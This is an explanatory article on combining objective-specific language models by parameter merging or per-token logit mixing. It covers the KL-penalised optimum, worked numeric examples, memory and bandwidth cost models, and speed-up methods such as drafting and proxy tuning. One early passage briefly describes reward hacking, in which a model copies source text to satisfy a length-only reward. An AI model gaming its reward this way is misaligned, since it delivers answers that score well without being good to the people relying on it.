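# Merged Models and Runtime Model Mixing: Serving Costs, Per-Request Control and Compatibility

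## Two ways to combine models trained for different objectives

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Developers shape the probabilities by training the model, and they usually want its answers to be helpful, harmless and factual. These objectives conflict. For example, a model that refuses every risky question is harmless but not very useful. Different users would also prefer different balances between the objectives.

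Developers can train a separate copy of a model for each objective and then combine the copies. Model merging averages the copies' parameters to produce a single new model. Runtime mixing keeps the copies separate, runs all of them on the same text and blends their predictions at every token. A merged model costs no more to run than one of the copies, but the balance between objectives is usually fixed before deployment. Runtime mixing costs more but allows a different balance for each request.

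### From one starting model to several

The starting model has normally been pre-trained on a large body of text and then trained on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The developer makes one copy per objective and trains each copy further to increase a reward, a numerical score for its answers. Each resulting model is an objective-specific model. The reward often comes from another network trained on people's comparisons between answers, in which case the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For example, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, turned one 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model into three separate models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour.

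Rewards are imperfect, and training on the reward alone tends to produce answers that score well without being good. A toy experiment by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, makes the problem easy to picture. Their reward paid for summaries of a certain length and nothing else, so a model could collect it by copying the source text and cutting it off at the right point. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then maximises

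average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and equals zero when they are identical. The number β sets the price of drifting. If it is too high, the copy barely changes; if it is too low, the copy exploits the flaws in its reward.

The best possible solution to this problem has a known form. For a prompt and a possible answer y,

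p_i(y) ∝ p_start(y) × exp(r_i(y) / β)

where r_i is the reward for objective i and the sign ∝ means "proportional to": one still has to rescale the results so that they sum to 1. In words, the trained copy is the starting model with every answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as tilting the starting model toward high-reward answers. The formula matters below, because runtime mixing rests on it.

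*DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, drops the penalty on the grounds that such a model can move far from its starting point anyway.

### Preference weights

Preference weights are non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and set how much each objective counts. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, the quantity to maximise is 0.7 times the helpfulness reward plus 0.3 times the harmlessness reward.

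Training a model on that weighted reward satisfies such a request, but a user who prefers weights of 0.6 and 0.4 needs another training run. Shi and colleagues point out that there are few objectives, often fewer than five, while the number of possible preferences is unbounded. With either merging or runtime mixing, developers train once per objective and apply the preference weights afterwards.

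### Merging

A merged model has the parameters

θ_merged = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

where θ_i stands for all the parameters of objective-specific model i and w_i for its preference weight. The operation runs number by number. If some parameter is 0.50 in the helpful model and 0.60 in the harmless one, then at weights of 0.7 and 0.3 the merged model gets 0.53.

Parameter averaging was in use before it was applied to conflicting objectives. In 2022 Wortsman and colleagues introduced "model soups", which average several models trained for the same objective under different training settings to make one more accurate model. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, instead averaged models that were each trained for a different reward, and the developer could choose the averaging coefficients after training. They found that setting the coefficients equal to the preference weights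 came close to the best available choice, as did trying several sets of coefficients on held-out examples and keeping the best.

Because networks are highly non-linear, averaging the parameters of two good ones could easily produce a bad one. Rame and colleagues attribute the method's success to the shared starting point, which keeps the copies' parameters close together during training. They describe this as a working hypothesis, supported by their experiments but not proven in general.

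### Runtime mixing

Runtime mixing combines probabilities instead of parameters. For each candidate token t, given the text so far,

p_mixed(t) ∝ p₁(t)^w₁ × p₂(t)^w₂ × … × pₙ(t)^wₙ

Softmax exponentiates logits, so raising a probability to the power w amounts to multiplying its logit by w, and multiplying probabilities amounts to adding logits. Any remaining constants cancel when the results are rescaled to sum to 1. In practice, the server runs every model, multiplies each model's logits by its preference weight, adds them up and applies softmax once.

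Shi and colleagues developed this into a general method called multi-objective decoding (MOD). Liu and colleagues had already worked out how to blend one trained model with its own starting model, and had given the formula for several rewards in an appendix.

Why multiply, when one could simply average the probabilities? The answer comes from the formula for a penalised model. Put it in place of each p_i and the product becomes

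p_start(y) × exp((w₁r₁(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y)) / β)

because the powers of p_start add up to 1. This is exactly the model that training on the weighted reward would have produced, under the same penalty. So in the ideal case runtime mixing delivers the retrained model without the retraining.

In the ideal case, all copies share a starting model and a value of β, since a copy trained under a weaker penalty influences the mixture more than its preference weight implies. Each copy must also have reached the optimum of its own training problem. Shi and colleagues show that small shortfalls do limited damage, because the mixture loses at most a fixed multiple of L if every copy's log-probabilities are within L of the optimum and no copy has drifted too far from the starting model.

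The argument depends on the penalty, as an example from Shi and colleagues shows. Suppose there are four possible answers. A scores 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and B scores the reverse. One of C and D scores a half on both rewards, and the other scores zero on both. At equal preference weights, A and B average out to zero, so the answer that scores a half is best. But without a penalty, one model puts all its probability on A and the other puts all of it on B. Neither model contains any information about whether C or D is better, so no method of combining the two can recover the best answer. With the penalty, both models still raise the probability of the better one relative to the other, which preserves that information.

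Both groups also depart from the derivation by applying its formula one token at a time. The derivation concerns whole answers, and the rescaling it calls for would require a sum over every possible answer. The exact mixture would also give more probability to tokens after which the models go on to agree, which the token-by-token approximation leaves out. Liu and colleagues tested this approximation by comparing blended models with models retrained from scratch at the matching penalty. On a summarisation task judged by another language model, the two won about equally often against a common opponent. On a stricter measure, how often a model gave the human-preferred summary the higher probability, the gap between them widened once the blend went beyond the trained model, with a multiplier above 1 on its logits. Preference weights as defined here never exceed 1.

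### An example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, two models score the first and third differently, and the user gives each objective a weight of one half.

| Token | Model 1 | Model 2 | Simple average | Runtime mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.363 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.274 |
| Last | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.363 |

A power of one half is a square root, so the first token gets √(0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.265, the middle token gets √(0.2 × 0.2) = 0.2, and the last also gets 0.265. These add up to about 0.729. Dividing each value by that total gives the final column.

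The middle token has gained probability, although neither model gave it more than 0.2, because multiplication lowers the values of tokens on which the models disagree. The first token averages 0.4 across the two models, but its geometric mean is only 0.265, while the middle token, on which they agree, stays at 0.2. Rescaling then raises all three values by the same factor, which lifts the middle token above 0.2. A very low probability from one model can nearly rule out a token. If one model gives a token 0.7 and the other gives it 0.0001, a simple average leaves it at 0.35, while the geometric mean is about 0.008 before rescaling. This can be appealing when the second model is the one trained for harmlessness.

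Shifting the preference weights to 0.8 and 0.2 moves the mixture to roughly (0.577, 0.243, 0.180), most of the way toward the first model. How much the middle token's gain matters depends on how the server picks tokens. MOD, as Shi and colleagues describe it, always takes the most probable token, so it would never choose the middle one here. A server that samples from the mixture would produce it about 27% of the time with equal weights, instead of 20%.

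### Where the two methods coincide and where they part

In one special case merging and runtime mixing are the same thing. Suppose that the copies share every layer except the last, and that the last layer is linear, meaning that it multiplies the incoming numbers h by a matrix M_i to produce the logits M_i h. Merging averages the matrices and then multiplies. Mixing multiplies first and then averages the logits. Because the layer is linear, the order makes no difference:

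(w₁M₁ + w₂M₂) h = w₁(M₁h) + w₂(M₂h)

Shi and colleagues point out this equivalence, and it applies to at least one practical system. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025) train a shared network with one linear output layer per objective and combine the layers' logits using the chosen weights. Averaging the output matrices beforehand with the same weights would give identical predictions.

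The equality fails once earlier layers differ. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a and then by b. In one copy a and b are both 1.1, and in the other both are 0.9. For an input of 1, the copies output 1.21 and 0.81, which average to 1.01, while the merged network has a = b = 1 and outputs 1.00. If the copies are twice as far apart, at 1.2 and 0.8, their outputs average to 1.04 and the merged network still outputs 1.00, so the gap is four times as large. Rame and colleagues prove more generally that when the parameters are close, merging approximates averaging the predictions, with an error that grows as the square of the distance between the copies.

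Averaging models whose weights are far apart can even destroy behaviour they share. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a and then by b. Copies with a = 2, b = 3 and with a = −2, b = −3 behave identically, since both multiply by 6, but their equal average multiplies by zero. Shi and colleagues construct the same failure in an attention layer, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, by flipping the signs of two matrices that affect the output only through their product. The flip does not affect runtime mixing, because the predictions stay the same. The case is contrived, and ordinary fine-tuning from a shared start is unlikely to produce it, but it shows that merging, unlike runtime mixing, depends on how a model stores its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

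### How a server runs a model

A few pieces of machinery determine what either method costs.

The *tokenizer* is the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens and numbers them. If two models have different tokenizers, entry 500 in their lists of logits stands for different tokens, so adding the lists makes no sense. MOD therefore requires its models to share a tokenizer. Merging requires them to share an architecture and starting parameters as well.

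Generation has two phases. In *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and computes the probabilities for the first new token. In *decoding*, it produces the answer one token at a time, with one pass per token. With runtime mixing, every model runs in both phases, and all of them continue from the same chosen token.

During these passes the attention layers compute intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token. The server stores them in a *key-value cache* so that it does not have to reprocess the earlier text at each step. The cache grows with the length of the text. Different parameters give different keys and values, so full models running side by side each need their own cache for the same conversation.

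A *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) is a small trained addition to a frozen base model. For a large matrix in the base, the developer trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it has two matrices of 4,096 by 16, with about 131,000 numbers in all, or less than 1% as many. Models trained for different objectives can therefore share one base and differ only in their adapters. Rame and colleagues trained their language models this way.

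### When the preference weights take effect

Both methods are often described as offering control at "test time", but this does not always mean control over each request. Rame and colleagues use the term for choosing coefficients after training, typically by trying several on sample prompts. A system can do this once and then serve every user the same model.

The earliest time to merge the models is before release, when the developer picks the preference weights and ships one set of parameters. Alternatively, a server operator can keep the objective-specific models and merge them when loading the model into memory. Different servers can then run different trade-offs, but all requests to one server share the same setting.

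With runtime mixing, each request can specify its own preference weights. These weights only multiply the models' logits, so two users of the same server can have different trade-offs at the same time. *Merge and Guide* (2025) aims for a model that adjusts to whatever preference weights the user specifies, and names the extra time and memory that several models require as a drawback of mixing. A server could in principle also merge models anew for every request, but with full models that means recomputing billions of parameters before the first token appears.

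Finally, the weights can change at each token within a single answer. *MATO* (2026) does this by running a separate branch of computation for each objective and rebalancing the objectives during decoding. An optimisation procedure, rather than the user, sets the exact mixture at each step.

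## What it costs to run several models for every token

Combining the predictions of several models takes very little computation. With three models and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the server performs 384,000 multiplications per token to apply the preference weights. If each model has 8 billion parameters, producing the logits takes about 24 billion multiplications in total. Running the models therefore accounts for almost all of the serving cost of runtime mixing, and that cost depends heavily on whether the models share hardware.

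### One step of the loop

At each step, the server sends the most recently chosen token to every model. Each model processes the token, adds the resulting keys and values to its own cache and returns its logits. The server mixes the logits using the request's preference weights and picks the next token. This repeats until the server picks the token that marks the end of the answer.

The server has to choose each token centrally. If each model picked its own next token, the models would soon be continuing different texts, and adding their logits would make no sense. A model also can't run ahead, because its cache would fill with entries for tokens that the mixture might reject. Yun, Ki and colleagues (2025) report in *When to Ensemble* that earlier systems for combining models typically avoided this problem by leaving out cache management. Such systems reprocess the whole text at every step,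 so their timings overstate how long a well-built mixture takes to run. Yun and colleagues instead correct each model's cache after every combined token. The plain loop needs no correction, because its models only process tokens that the server has already chosen.

The sum needs every model's logits, so each decoding step must wait for the slowest model. In *TokenRouter*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured 6.0 milliseconds (ms) per step for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 27.9 ms for one with 32 billion. If the two ran side by side in a mixture, the small model would be idle for nearly four-fifths of every step. TokenRouter sends each token to one model instead of mixing several, so each model can work through different requests at its own speed. A mixture cannot do this for a single answer, because every token needs all the models. Copies of one starting model are the same size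 and spend little time waiting for each other, but Shi and colleagues also mixed two 13-billion-parameter models with a 7-billion-parameter one.

Every model must also process the prompt to fill its own cache. But the caches depend only on the text and the models, so two users who ask about the same long document with different preference weights can share its caches.

Some mixing rules require the server to run the starting model in addition to one model per objective. The starting model cancels out of the mixing formula under the KL penalty, but Shi and colleagues also derive rules for other penalties, and these use the starting model's probabilities at every step.

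### A cost model

Let B be the number of requests that the server processes together, called the batch size, and T the total number of tokens in those requests so far, prompts included. Model i then needs

memory_i = parameter bytes_i + T × cache bytes per token_i

and one decoding step takes that model at least as long as the larger of

memory_i / memory bandwidth  and  2 × B × parameters_i / arithmetic rate.

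The first is the time it takes at every step to move the parameters and cached entries from the accelerator's main memory to its processing units. The second is the time for the calculation, counting one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. This count leaves out the arithmetic inside the attention layers, which is small for short texts.

Running M models of equal size instead of one multiplies parameter memory, cache memory, memory traffic and arithmetic by M. If the models take turns on one accelerator, the time per step is the sum of their times. If each model has its own accelerator, a step takes as long as the slowest model, plus the time to exchange the logits and the chosen token.

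### Why memory traffic usually limits decoding

When a model writes one answer for one user, the accelerator fetches billions of parameters for each token and uses each parameter for a single multiplication and addition. Its processing units spend most of their time waiting for data. In prefill, each fetched parameter is used for all the prompt's tokens at once, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving*, a survey of cache management by Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes several systems that run prefill and decoding on separate hardware for this reason. With runtime mixing of M models, such a system would have to make M caches available to the decoding hardware for every request.

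Larger batches should raise throughput, because one fetch of the parameters serves every request in the batch. *Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on an H100 accelerator with 64 GB of memory, using four models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Raising the batch size from 1 to 256 increased the throughput of a 2.7-billion-parameter model from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second, a factor of 34 where perfect scaling would have given 256. Memory traffic was still the limit at large batch sizes, although some earlier studies had assumed that arithmetic would be. In the attention layers at the largest batch sizes, memory traffic ran at more than 90% of the hardware's limit and arithmetic at less than 4%.

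Requests in a batch share the models' parameters, but each has its own cached keys and values, so cache traffic grows with the batch. The attention calculation performed only 0.5 to 1 operation per byte fetched, whatever the batch size. In runtime mixing, larger batches therefore spread the loading of the extra parameters over more requests, but they don't reduce the extra cache traffic for each request.

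These measurements come from fairly small models with an older design that stores separate keys and values for every attention head (one of several attention calculations that each layer runs in parallel). Many newer models share keys and values between heads, which reduces cache traffic. With shared keys and values and short texts, large batches could well reach the arithmetic limit.

Recasens and colleagues also ran several copies of one model side by side on a single accelerator, which is close to what a mixture on shared hardware would do. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model at a batch size of 96, the time between tokens rose from 13.8 ms with one copy to 19.0 ms with two and 31.5 ms with four. Four copies took 2.3 times as long per step rather than four times, partly because each copy could use the accelerator while another was waiting for the CPU. A mixture would probably gain less,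 because the copies in the experiment answered separate requests and never had to wait for one another. Larger models also leave less of the accelerator's capacity unused. At the largest batch size, the 1.3-billion-parameter model used 48% of the available memory bandwidth on average during decoding, against 77% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

When arithmetic is the limit, as in prefill, the accelerator has no spare processing capacity. Running three models on it therefore takes about three times as long as running one, even if they run simultaneously. Techniques that use idle processing units, such as checking several drafted tokens in one pass, also lose much of their advantage.

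### An example with three 8-billion-parameter models

Suppose each of three models has 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits, or 16 GB per model. Each model has 32 layers and caches keys and values for 8 heads per layer, with 128 numbers per head. One token then takes up

32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

in each model's cache. Assume an accelerator with 80 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second. The specifications are illustrative assumptions, and the results are calculations rather than measurements.

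With one model and one user, reading the parameters takes at least 16 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 4.8 ms per step, which allows about 209 tokens per second. Running three models one after another for each token takes at least 14.3 ms, which allows about 70 tokens per second. Both speeds are faster than most people read, so some users would hardly notice the difference.

The loss of capacity is more serious. One model leaves 64 GB free, enough to cache about 488,000 tokens. Three models leave 32 GB, and every token needs space in three caches, so there is room for only about 81,000 tokens, a sixth as many.

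The table shows the effect on a busy server that accepts as many requests as fit, each holding 2,000 tokens.

| Arrangement | Shortest step, one user | Cached tokens | Requests at once | Step when full | Tokens per second per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one accelerator | 4.8 ms | 488,000 | 244 | 24 ms | 10,200 |
| Three models, one accelerator | 14.3 ms | 81,000 | 40 | 24 ms | 1,700 |
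| Three models, three accelerators | 4.8 ms plus exchange | 488,000 | 244 | 24 ms plus exchange | 3,400 |

A full accelerator reads nearly all of its 80 GB at every step, which takes about 24 ms whether it holds one model or three. Each step advances 244 answers with one model but only 40 with three. Giving each of the three models its own accelerator triples the hardware but doubles the output per accelerator compared with sharing one. Sharing therefore makes sense mainly when traffic is light.

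A server with three accelerators could also split every model across all of them and run the models in turn. Ideally, this gives the same speed and capacity as one accelerator per model and avoids idle time when the models differ in size. For two 13-billion-parameter models and a 7-billion one, reading the parameters would take 6.6 ms per step, compared with 7.8 ms if each model had its own accelerator. However, the accelerators have to exchange data within every layer. In Fu and colleagues' *TokenRouter* experiments, spreading the 32-billion-parameter model over two accelerators instead of one raised the whole system's throughput by 41% with one request and 23% with four. Splitting the 0.6-billion-parameter model as well added less than 1%.

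Prefill adds to the wait before the first token. If we also assume that the accelerator performs 1,000 trillion operations per second, a 2,000-token prompt takes at least 32 ms with one model and 96 ms with three run one after another. At that rate, the arithmetic of a decoding step would take as long as reading the parameters only when about 300 requests shared a batch. But 300 requests of 2,000 tokens do not fit in memory, so memory traffic still limits decoding speed in this example. In the tests by Recasens and colleagues, where prompts averaged 161 tokens and answers 338, prefill took up at most about 5% of the total time. Repeated prefill would take up a much larger share in applications with long documents and short answers.

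These times are lower bounds because real accelerators do not sustain their full bandwidth and each step has fixed overheads that do not shrink with the model. In the *TokenRouter* measurements, the larger model had 53 times as many parameters as the smaller one and ran on twice as many accelerators, but its steps took less than five times as long. This suggests that fixed overheads made up much of the small model's time. The capacities are upper bounds because servers also need working memory. According to Recasens and colleagues, the open-source serving engine vLLM sets aside 10% of the accelerator's memory by default. In the example, that leaves room for about 427,000 cached tokens with one model and 61,000 with three, so the reduction from running three models becomes sevenfold.

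Storing the cache at lower precision increases capacity in every row by the same factor, so the sixfold loss remains. But storing the parameters at 8 bits instead of 16 would reduce the loss to just under fourfold, because it would leave 72 GB free with one model and 56 GB with three.

### Measured speeds

There are few direct measurements of runtime mixing on current serving engines. Most published figures from 2025 and 2026 come from research code, from systems that average probabilities instead of adding logits, or from systems that use only one model per token. The figures for averaging still give some idea of the cost, because averaging also requires every model to run for each token.

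Running each model on a separate accelerator probably does not preserve the speed of a single model. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that running the models simultaneously on separate devices was only slightly faster than running them in turn, which it attributes to communication between the devices at every token. The paper's method picks one model at random for each token, which gives the same distribution as averaging the models' probabilities. It ran 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as the conventional approach and about as fast as a single model, so running all the models takes roughly 1.78 to 2.68 times as long as running one. The method does not apply directly to runtime mixing, which multiplies probabilities instead of averaging them.

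*Speculative Ensemble* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that running models in sequence is considerably slower. Letting one model draft tokens for the others to check speeds this up by a factor of 1.11 to 2.23. Yun and colleagues give each model its own accelerator and come close to the latency of a single model, but only by combining predictions at a minority of tokens.

The amount of data that the devices exchange depends on the batch size. With 128,000 logits at 2 bytes each, every model sends 256,000 bytes per request at each step. A single request's logits take very little time to send, so any delay comes mostly from coordinating the devices. For the 244 requests in the example, the logits add up to 62 MB per model. Sending them over a connection of 3.7 GB per second would take about 17 ms, which is most of the length of a step. Runtime mixing at high volume therefore needs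 either much faster connections or a way to send only the logits of the most likely tokens. Fu and colleagues tested TokenRouter on two machines with a 3.7 GB per second connection, and throughput fell by between 3% and 14% compared with a single machine, but TokenRouter sends tokens between models, which take only a few bytes each.

### What current serving engines support

Open-source serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang handle batching and cache management for many users. Fu and colleagues explain in *TokenRouter* that both are built to serve one model at a time, on the assumption that it can use all the cache memory on its accelerator. With several models, an operator runs out of memory under full load if each model's reservation is too large, and wastes capacity if it is too small. TokenRouter therefore calculates the largest number of tokens for which every model's cache will fit,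 which gives the figure of 81,000 in the example.

A developer could try to mix models by running each one on an ordinary server and combining the results in a separate program. The first obstacle is getting the logits. According to an answer on vLLM's discussion forum, *How to obtain the logits of LLM*, the engine's public interface returns log-probabilities for generated tokens but not the full logits at each step, and getting those requires modifying the source code. Log-probabilities would work just as well, but exact mixing requires one for every token in the vocabulary.

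The second obstacle is the overhead of passing each token between servers. The TokenRouter paper compares its system with a baseline that has one standard SGLang server per model and a dispatcher that passes each token between them. Near the end of a 2,048-token answer, an average step on the small model's side took about 37 ms, of which running the model took 1.56 ms. Roughly 85% of the time went on looking up, locking and updating the cache, because the server treated each returning token as a new request. Throughput fell by 58% to 85% when the maximum answer length rose from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. A mixture built this way would have much the same overhead, because it also returns to each server at every token.

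Published research code for switching between models can be much slower than running the large model alone. Co-LLM switches between a 7-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model, and its original implementation runs each on a separate vLLM server. When Fu and colleagues tested this code with one request at a time, it produced 2.8 tokens per second, compared with 36 for the large model alone. The same method reached 28.6 on TokenRouter. With four requests at once, the original code produced 3.5 tokens per second, the large model alone produced 135, and Co-LLM on TokenRouter produced 76. TokenRouter removed most of the slowdown but not all of it, even though Co-LLM does not have to run both models for every token.

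Mixing the models inside an engine avoids the repeated requests. vLLM's documentation lists custom logits processors, which are functions that change a model's logits before the engine picks a token. *Logits Processing*, from NVIDIA's documentation for its Dynamo serving framework, describes a similar interface that gives the function the tokens so far and the model's logits at every decoding step. A developer could use such a function to add in the logits of other models, but the developer's own code would have to run those models and manage their caches. vLLM can already run two models together when a draft model proposes tokens for the main model to check, but these roles are fixed and the final probabilities normally come from the main model alone.

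## Ways to reduce the cost of runtime mixing

Mixing M full models requires M sets of parameters, M caches and M passes for every token. Developers can reduce all three. A few methods do so while producing exactly the same mixture. The rest replace part of the mixture with something that needs less memory or compute, which often reduces per-request control.

### Sharing one base model

If the objective-specific models are adapters on one base model, the server needs to store the base only once. It puts M copies of each conversation into the batch, one row per adapter. Every row uses the same base parameters, so the accelerator fetches them once per step for the whole batch. The server then mixes the M outputs as usual, and the result is the same as running the M adapted models separately.

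Each row still needs its own cache, because an adapter changes the keys and values. In the earlier example of three 8-billion-parameter models on an 80 GB accelerator, sharing the base leaves about 64 GB for caches instead of 32 GB, ignoring the adapters' own memory. That is enough for about 163,000 tokens, compared with 81,000 for three full models and 488,000 for one, so capacity is a third of a single model's instead of a sixth. The output of a full accelerator doubles from about 1,700 to 3,400 tokens per second. For a single user, each step would take about 5 ms instead of 14 ms. Prefill gains almost nothing, because arithmetic limits its speed and every row still needs the full calculation. Summing the adapters' contributions inside one pass would also remove the extra caches, but it produces a merged model instead of a mixture.

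*MATO* goes further and does without adapters. Its branches all run the same unmodified model, each with a different written instruction, such as a request for cheerful and amusing answers. For K objectives there are K + 2 branches: one per objective, one whose instruction lists all the objectives, and one with no such instruction. The server combines them as

p(t) ∝ p_all(t) × p₁(t)^w₁ × … × p_K(t)^w_K

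where p_all comes from the branch that lists every objective. The remaining branch serves as a baseline. For each objective, the server keeps a running total S_k of how much more probable the objective's instruction made the chosen tokens, measured in log-probability against that baseline. It then replaces the user's preference weights with values proportional to w_k × exp(−S_k/τ), which gives more influence to objectives that the answer has neglected so far. A larger τ keeps the values closer to what the user asked for. Finally, 80 rounds of optimisation push the combined distribution further from the baseline. These rounds work on the probabilities alone and need no further model passes.

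Running the branches one after another took 0.16 seconds per token with two objectives, 0.24 with four and 0.56 with ten. Each additional objective added about 0.05 seconds, which is also how long a single trained model took per token in the same paper. Running the branches as a batch took 0.12 seconds with two objectives and 0.15 with ten, so going from four branches to twelve added only a quarter to the time. Mixing two separately trained models with MOD took 0.12 seconds. Even a single 8-billion-parameter model took ten times as long per token as the lower bound in the earlier example, so software overheads and older hardware probably account for much of these times. On a busy server, the extra rows would also take up cache space that other requests could use.

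This approach needs no training, whereas preparing the models for MOD took 131 hours. But instructions separate objectives less dependably. *MATO* uses the log-probability differences as a stand-in for rewards, and they ranked the objectives in the same order as a language model acting as judge in only 66% to 72% of cases. Listing all the preferences in one prompt also worked nearly as well with two objectives. It took 0.06 seconds per token and scored 4.31 out of 5, against 4.33 for the full method. With six objectives the gap was wider, at 3.51 against 3.88. *MATO* suggests that the single prompt may be the better choice for two to four objectives when responses must be fast.

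### Mixing only where the models disagree

If every model would choose the same next token, combining their predictions changes nothing. Yun and colleagues use this fact in a method called SAFE. One model, the drafter, writes five tokens on its own, always taking its most probable one. The other models then check all five in a single pass each. SAFE keeps a drafted token without combining any distributions if either of two conditions holds:

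- every checking model also ranks the token first;
- the token's probability, averaged over all the models, is above one half.

Either condition guarantees that the drafted token is the most probable one in the averaged distribution. A token that every model ranks first also has the highest average probability, and if a token's average probability is above a half, no other token can match it. At the first token that meets neither condition, the server averages the distributions and substitutes the most probable token. It then discards the rest of the draft and the corresponding cache entries, and the drafter continues from the new token.

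SAFE was designed for models with different tokenizers, so it also does not combine predictions in the middle of a word that another model's tokenizer encodes as one token. Copies of one starting model always pass this check.

Yun and colleagues paired InternLM3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B. SAFE combined their predictions at 4% to 5% of tokens on two mathematics benchmarks and at 10% to 14% on three general ones. Its average accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 82.9% for the better model alone and 75.1% for averaging at every token. Averaging at every token scored low largely because the models' tokenizers differ. With Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, which split more than 99% of common English words identically, it scored 54.0% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 55.6% for SAFE. SAFE may therefore make mixing copies of one model faster, but with little or no gain in accuracy.

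The share of combined tokens is also a weaker indicator of serving cost than it seems. In these experiments, combining distributions took a lot of computation because the server had to match up two large vocabularies. Copies of one model share a vocabulary, so combining their logits takes almost no computation. Their savings come from running the checking models once per block of five tokens instead of once per token. All the models stay in memory, each with its own cache.

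The method needs care with preference weights. Yun and colleagues give a version of the second condition for weighted averages, but runtime mixing multiplies probabilities instead of averaging them. The first condition still works, because a token that every model ranks first also has the largest product, but the second can accept the wrong token. Suppose the preference weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the first model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the second gives them 0.11 and 0.89. A's weighted average is 0.502, so the condition accepts it, even though B has the larger weighted product (0.47 against 0.43 before rescaling). The server can avoid this error by computing the mixed logits at every drafted position, since the checking passes have already produced everything it needs.

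It is also unclear how often models trained for different objectives would disagree. Yun and colleagues tested general-purpose models on questions with correct answers. Two copies of one model, one trained to be helpful and the other to be harmless, might agree on most tokens but disagree on the few that determine whether the answer is a refusal.

### Drafting with one model and checking against the mixture

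Many servers sample from the distribution instead of always taking the most probable token. A drafted token can then no longer pass just because every model likes it best, since the mixture should sometimes produce other tokens. The server instead accepts drafted token t with probability

min(1, p_mixed(t) / p_draft(t)).

If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens that are more probable under the mixture than under the drafter, in proportion to p_mixed − p_draft. Together, the two steps reproduce the mixture's distribution exactly. Speculative decoding, a standard technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one, uses the same rule with the large model in place of the mixture.

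The chance of acceptance is the sum, over all tokens, of the smaller of the probabilities given by the drafting model and the mixture. In the earlier example with three tokens, model 1 gave them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the equal mixture was (0.363, 0.274, 0.363). If model 1 drafts, the chance of acceptance is 0.363 + 0.2 + 0.1 ≈ 0.66. At preference weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the mixture is closer to model 1, so the chance rises to 0.88. The server should therefore let the model with the largest preference weight draft, choosing separately for each request. Requests for an even balance will usually run more slowly than requests that strongly favor one model.

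If three models of equal size share an accelerator and one drafts four tokens at a time, each round needs four drafting passes and two checking passes. Assuming every token has the same chance of acceptance, a round yields about 2.4 tokens on average when that chance is 0.66 and 3.3 when it is 0.88. Ordinary mixing would need three passes per token, so drafting is 1.2 times as fast in the first case and 1.7 times in the second. Both estimates fall within the 1.11 to 2.23 times speedup range of *Speculative Ensemble*, the drafting system described earlier.

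The estimates also assume that checking four tokens takes as long as processing one, which is roughly true only when memory traffic limits speed.

When the models run on separate accelerators, ordinary mixing takes the time of only one pass per token, because the models run simultaneously. A round of drafting takes the time of five passes and yields at most four tokens, so in theory it is slower. In practice it may still be faster, because the accelerators exchange data once per round instead of once per token. While one model drafts, the accelerators that hold the other models can also work on other requests. Drafting saves no memory, whether or not the models share accelerators, but it preserves the full mixture, including each request's choice of preference weights. Yun and colleagues point out that existing drafting systems require all models to share a tokenizer, as copies of one model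 do.

### Steering a large model with small ones

A mixture of large models is expensive in proportion to their size, but the tuned models do not have to be large. In 2024 Alisa Liu and colleagues introduced proxy tuning, which takes the logits of a large untuned model and adds the difference between a small tuned model and the same small model before tuning. With several objectives, the sum becomes

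large + w₁(small₁ − small_start) + … + wₙ(smallₙ − small_start)

where each term stands for a model's logits.

This should work because, under the formula for a penalised model, the difference between the two small models' log-probabilities for an answer is the reward divided by β, plus a constant that doesn't affect the choice of answer. Adding this difference to a large model's log-probabilities makes high-reward answers more likely, as tuning the large model would have done. In the ideal case, it doesn't matter which model the reward estimate came from.

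Suppose the large model has 70 billion parameters and each small one has 7 billion. Guiding the large model toward three objectives takes three small tuned models and one small untuned one. The five models have 98 billion parameters in total, which take up 196 GB at 16 bits, 40% more than the large model alone. A full mixture of three tuned copies of the large model would take up 420 GB, three times as much as one copy. With guidance, the developer never has to train the large model, and each request can still set its own preference weights.

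The weakness of this approach is that a small guidance model may recognise an openly harmful answer but be unable to judge a subtle one that only the large model could write. The smaller the guidance model, the more the combined system depends on that model's judgement carrying over to text it could not have written itself.

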